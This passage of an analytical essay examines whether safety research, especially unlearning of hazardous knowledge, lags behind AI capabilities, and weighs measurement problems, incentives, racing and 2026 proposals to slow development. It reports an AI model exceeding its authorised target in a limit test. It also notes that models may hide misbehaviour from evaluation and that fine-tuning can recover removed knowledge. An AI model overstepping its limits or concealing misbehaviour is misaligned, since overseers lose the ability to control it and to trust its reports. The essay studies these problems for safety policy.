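where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and restrain them. If the first grows faster than the second, G increases. But that follows from the definition and isn't evidence that it is happening, because nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity. Converting both to scores between 0 and 1 wouldn't make them comparable.

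The same history can be accurately described as a widening gap or a constant one, depending on how the gap is measured. Suppose capability doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and each year's safeguards are good enough for the previous year's models. From the second year on, the difference between capability and the level the safeguards can handle grows from 1 to 2 to 4, but the ratio stays at 2 and the delay stays at one year.

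A slow response doesn't settle the matter either. Sienicki and Sienicki write the delay as

τ_capability < τ_response,

which means that important changes to AI systems come more often than people can assess them and respond adequately. If developers release a much stronger model every four months and need twelve months to prepare safeguards for it, the inequality holds. The gap still needn't widen, because existing safeguards may already cover the new model, or the developer may postpone the release until the new ones are ready. Equally, a gap that stays the same may have been dangerous from the start.

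Safety methods don't all progress at the same pace, so slow progress in unlearning isn't evidence that all safety work is slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed the limits it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test, and models may do worse on one that somebody else designs. But on this measure, safety improved about as fast between the two models as any capability score did.

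### Which version of the claim holds up

A fair comparison is possible only for hazardous knowledge. Each year, an independent team could take the strongest open-weight model, apply the best unlearning method, fine-tune the result for a fixed number of steps, and count how many dangerous questions it can still answer. The count would reflect both how much hazardous knowledge new models contain and how much of it the methods permanently remove.

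The share of questions a model can still answer after unlearning could stay level even if capabilities and unlearning were both improving quickly. If one year's model can answer 50% of the questions and unlearning permanently removes a fifth of that knowledge, 40% remains. If the next year's model can answer 80% and a much better method removes half, 40% still remains. A steady rise in this share would be good evidence that the gap is widening, but the published experiments differ too much in their models, questions and amounts of fine-tuning to be compared over time.

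The evidence does support the narrower claim that models are gaining hazardous knowledge while developers still lack a reliable way to remove it. Every unlearning method that outsiders have tested hard has either been reversed or badly damaged the model. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within about a year, so some may be released before developers have a method that avoids both problems. This gives developers enough reason not to rely on unlearning when they publish a model's weights, even without a common unit for comparing unlearning with capabilities or a trend in the gap between them.

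Unlearning would no longer lag behind capabilities if an independent team fine-tuned a large unlearned model for thousands of steps on closely related texts and the dangerous knowledge didn't return. This standard isn't impossible, since O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, withstood 10,000 such steps in their developers' own tests.

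## Explanations for the lag, and objections to them

The best way to get a reliable unlearning method depends on why researchers don't have one. If too few people work on the problem, governments and companies can fund more researchers. If companies have little reason to use the methods, better research won't change much. If unlearning is inherently difficult, even a well-funded field may not catch up with capabilities.

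### Too few people and too little money

Most AI researchers work on something other than safety. In 2019, only 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, were about AI safety (0.3%). In 2026, counting only ICLR and ICML, 999 of 11,979 were (8.3%). These counts come from using a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, by title and abstract, into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

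One objection is that safety's share of research grew about 25-fold in seven years, yet unlearning still lagged. But the yearly number of safety papers rose by 990 while the number of other papers rose by nearly 8,300, so the gap between them widened even as safety's share grew. Whether safety is catching up depends on whether the ratio or the absolute gap matters.

The count is also limited because the line between safety and reliability is blurred, and because it covers conference papers but not workshop papers, company reports or companies' unpublished work. It divides safety papers into 17 subjects, the largest being interpretability with 657 papers, and unlearning isn't one of them. A paper on deleting personal data may not count as safety at all. The 25-fold growth is therefore weak evidence of how much effort went into unlearning.

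*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) applies a similar method to three companies' publications. It uses a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. Up to the end of 2025, the share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, despite Anthropic's reputation for caution. The fall may mean only that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more. The method also counts a short blog post the same as a year's research.

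Estimates of safety staff depend even more on definitions. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, compares spending on safety roles to "a rounding error". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%). About 200 of them were at OpenAI, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts OpenAI's number at 15, probably because it is meant to count only teams that do technical safety research full time. Its total for the whole field was 604, 25% more than its earlier growth model had predicted.

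Safety researchers are a small minority by either count, but a shortage of people can at best partly explain why unlearning lags, since there are more than 180 papers on unlearning in language models alone. Extra money might help most if spent on computing time, because many unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and methods that work on one model may fail on a larger one.

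### Forgetting is hard to measure

Lizzo and Heck point out that ordinary training gives researchers straightforward signals, such as accuracy or how well the model predicts text. An engineer can try many variations and keep the best. Unlearning needs separate scores for forgetting and for retained abilities, and a good forgetting score may mean only that the test missed information still in the model.

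Testing many variations and choosing the best can make a flawed benchmark more misleading. Suppose a benchmark wrongly passes 10% of methods that hide knowledge instead of removing it. If the benchmark's errors are independent, a team that tries 50 such methods has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of finding at least one that passes. The team could then publish that method as a success in good faith.

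*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that current benchmarks can create a "false sense of progress". WMDP, for example, tests retained knowledge with questions far from the hazardous subject, so it can miss damage to neighbouring subjects. It also tests hazardous knowledge only with direct questions. The paper proposes an extended version, WMDP++, which adds recovery tests and safe but expert-level questions close to the hazardous material.

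Models that handle both images and text have similar problems. According to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), researchers often test such models on the same examples they used for unlearning. The paper retested nine methods on new examples and real-world knowledge, with settings tuned for each method. The methods often generalised poorly, and their ranking changed.

A well-designed test takes a lot of work to build, because someone has to decide exactly what the model should forget and which questions fall on each side of that boundary. Xu and colleagues call this a bottleneck in evaluation.

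But capabilities are also hard to measure, and they have advanced anyway. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, who sees "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, he suggests, companies may be training on the test. Customers, however, provide a second check on capabilities. Programmers soon notice if a model with excellent scores writes bad code, but hardly anyone would notice if a model still held a phone number that should have been removed.

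Better tests seem to help. After Deeb and Roger published their relearning test, Xiao and colleagues used the same design to develop a method that left far less of the knowledge recoverable than RMU did. This supports the measurement explanation and suggests that paying independent groups to build and run harder tests would be a fairly cheap remedy.

Regulation based on such tests can't work well until the tests exist. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticised a framework from OpenAI on these grounds. The framework describes federal preemption, which would limit states' power to pass their own AI laws, in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors its other rules depend on.

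### Blocking is cheaper than removing

A company that keeps its model's weights private can put a filter around the model in an afternoon and change it the next day, without making the model less capable. Unlearning takes longer to test and can damage the product. The unlearning method CUT, for example, lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's general knowledge score by 3.9 percentage points, a large loss when rivals compete on such scores.

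In 2025, Ren and colleagues looked for real-world uses of unlearning and found no commercial product that explicitly offered it or claimed to include it. They also point out that unlearning benchmarks use their own measures of retained ability, while companies rely on internal tests before a release. A company therefore can't easily tell from a paper how much unlearning would harm its own model.

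The lack of products may not mean that companies have little incentive to remove knowledge, because they would also avoid unlearning if they thought the methods didn't work. Open-weight developers are a better comparison because they can't rely on filters, which gives them more reason to use unlearning. But they rarely report even testing what their models can do after harmful fine-tuning. Their incentives may also be weak, because most of the harm from a misused model falls on other people.

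If incentives are the main problem, the law can change them. A developer has a reason to remove a memorised song from a model if a court treats it as a copy, but a regulator that accepts a filter instead gives the developer no such reason. Making developers liable for harm could also help, although it might be hard to prove that an attacker learned a crucial step from a particular downloaded model.

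### Competition leaves little time

Companies may also release models faster than anyone can test them. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share one rate-limited connection with other testers, so they can't run large experiments. Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that building one responsibly would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

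*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument for racing before criticising it. The paper uses countries as its example, but the argument also applies to companies. The numbers in the first two rows below come from the paper and show how good each outcome is for one competitor, though only their order matters.

| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
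|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, less 1.5 for the added danger | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also raises the risk of catastrophes that would hurt the winner. The third row illustrates this with an invented penalty of 1.5. Racing is then worse than holding back if the rival holds back, but still better if the rival races. Each competitor's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, which gives both a reason to seek an agreement they can verify.

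Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that competition can drive standards down but thinks it can also raise them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. This is his account of his own company. The approach also works best for practices that job candidates can see, and few candidates are likely to choose an employer for its relearning tests.

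Some of the shortage of testing time comes from how testers get access to models, more than from the pace of releases. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that outside testers depend on companies' goodwill for access and so have to stay on good terms with them. A law giving testers a right of access for a minimum period would help even if companies kept releasing models at the same rate.

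Slowing down could also delay some of the research it was meant to help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument that safety researchers need the most capable models, to study and to use as assistants. This is partly true of unlearning, since before Qwen3-32B existed, nobody could have known that RMU would fail on it. But researchers haven't solved unlearning for models from 2023 either, so they have plenty to work on without stronger ones.

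### The task itself may be the obstacle

One explanation for the lag is that knowledge is harder to remove from a model than to add. Developers can add knowledge through training without knowing where the model stores it or what it is connected to. Each useful text lowers the loss, and a single mistake usually matters little. To remove knowledge, they have to identify it, separate it from what the model should keep, and check every way it might return. Where useful and harmful knowledge overlap, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

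Progress in filtering supports this explanation. In one project, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood more fine-tuning than any unlearning method has in outsiders' tests, even though far more papers have been published on unlearning than on filtering. The project needed substantial computing power to train models from scratch, but the comparison suggests that it is easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it later.

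However, unlearning may be hard without being impossible. Xiao and colleagues' results were much better than RMU's, and arbitrary facts such as phone numbers don't overlap with useful knowledge the way chemistry does. A new training method could also make later removal easier, as removable modules already do in small models.

If this explanation is right, funders should put less money into new loss functions for models that are already trained and more into changing how developers train models. Regulators should also avoid setting deadlines for a kind of removal that nobody knows how to achieve.

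### Whether AI can speed up safety research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, and they could do safety research too. They already help with unlearning. GPT-4 picked out the distinctive expressions for the Harry Potter experiment, and a language model collected the specialist terms for O'Brien and colleagues' filter. An AI agent could also test thousands of combinations of settings or write the questions for a new benchmark.

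Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, agree that automation could speed up both safety and capabilities research, but warn that safety may gain less because it is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. An agent that tries thousands of unlearning methods against a weak test will find one that passes, much like the team with 50 methods but faster. Automation also helps people trying to recover the removed knowledge. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used one language model to reword their questions and another to mark the answers.

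There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether AI has made safety teams more or less productive than other teams. They recommend that companies find out by testing AI systems on both kinds of research and by surveying staff. More demanding experiments would randomly assign tasks to people with and without AI help. Companies could start the surveys almost immediately, and the results would show whether AI is likely to narrow or widen the gap.

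### Whether unlearning is a fair test of safety research

Unlearning could lag because researchers have sensibly chosen other methods. If filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out more reliably, and monitoring catches misuse of models on a company's own servers, researchers should move to those methods. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar choice in December 2026, when Lindsey announced that it was shifting towards monitoring and other work with quicker benefits.

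This objection is persuasive when the model is closed and its developer foresaw the danger. But the lag is a real gap, whatever its cause, for a hospital that has to remove one patient's record from a finished model, or for a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in weights it is about to publish. The developer can't monitor the model once it runs on other people's computers.

A related objection is that unlearning is a poor guide to other safety techniques. Its standard is unusually strict, because the result must match a model that may never have existed, whereas a monitor only has to catch enough misbehaviour. Scores on OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their limits improved quickly between two models. However, fine-tuning reverses both unlearning and ordinary safety training. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable guide to other protections that developers add to a finished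 model's weights, but a poor one to filters, monitoring or secure computing systems.

### Proposals to slow development

In 2026, several groups proposed slowing capabilities development so that safety work could catch up. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories say each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

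A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on companies to agree on a joint pace that outsiders could verify, until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. That condition would be hard to apply because there is no agreed unit for comparing safety and capabilities.

In the same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two would now be very useful. His plan has three steps:

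1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlines legislation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the legislation would include risk assessments, audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

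Anthropic has also acted alone on a smaller scale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also plans an experimental 14-day wait before using its most advanced new models for capabilities research. Yet *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, which is possible even with a six-week delay.

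One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to let companies use a model for AI research only once it is, say, nine months old. The group would prefer a limit on risk, as judged by outside assessors, but says this needs more preparation. The Institute for Progress would wait until automated research crossed a danger threshold, then encourage companies to move people and computing power into safety work or new uses for existing models.

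Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction of Amodei's September essay. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but by early December there were no new laws.

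David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks companies are free to slow down voluntarily and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, which is the problem the July signatories described.

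Other critics want stricter control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company he believes is winning. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate", so persuading others to match them wouldn't be enough. He and Amodei agree that liability should stay in place but can't ensure safety by itself.

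*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of the risk that people lose control of AI to show that the value of a slowdown depends on how productive safety research is. In its example, the most advanced system would pose about 57 times the monthly risk that the regulator allows, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months.

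Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can accept a further 12 before a rival catches up, so the deadline is 30 months. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the safety work takes about 34 months, and no schedule can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements, and they aren't specific to unlearning, but the same reasoning applies. Extra time would help much more if unlearning lags because testing is rushed than if it lags because useful and harmful knowledge can't be separated.

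Amodei's proposed wait of two to three months would be too short for the kind of relearning test that exposed RMU's weakness, since that test came after seven months. The wait would also restrict using a new model to build the next one, but wouldn't by itself delay the release of weights. To give unlearning researchers more time where they need it most, a rule would have to require outside fine-tuning tests before a developer publishes a capable model's weights.
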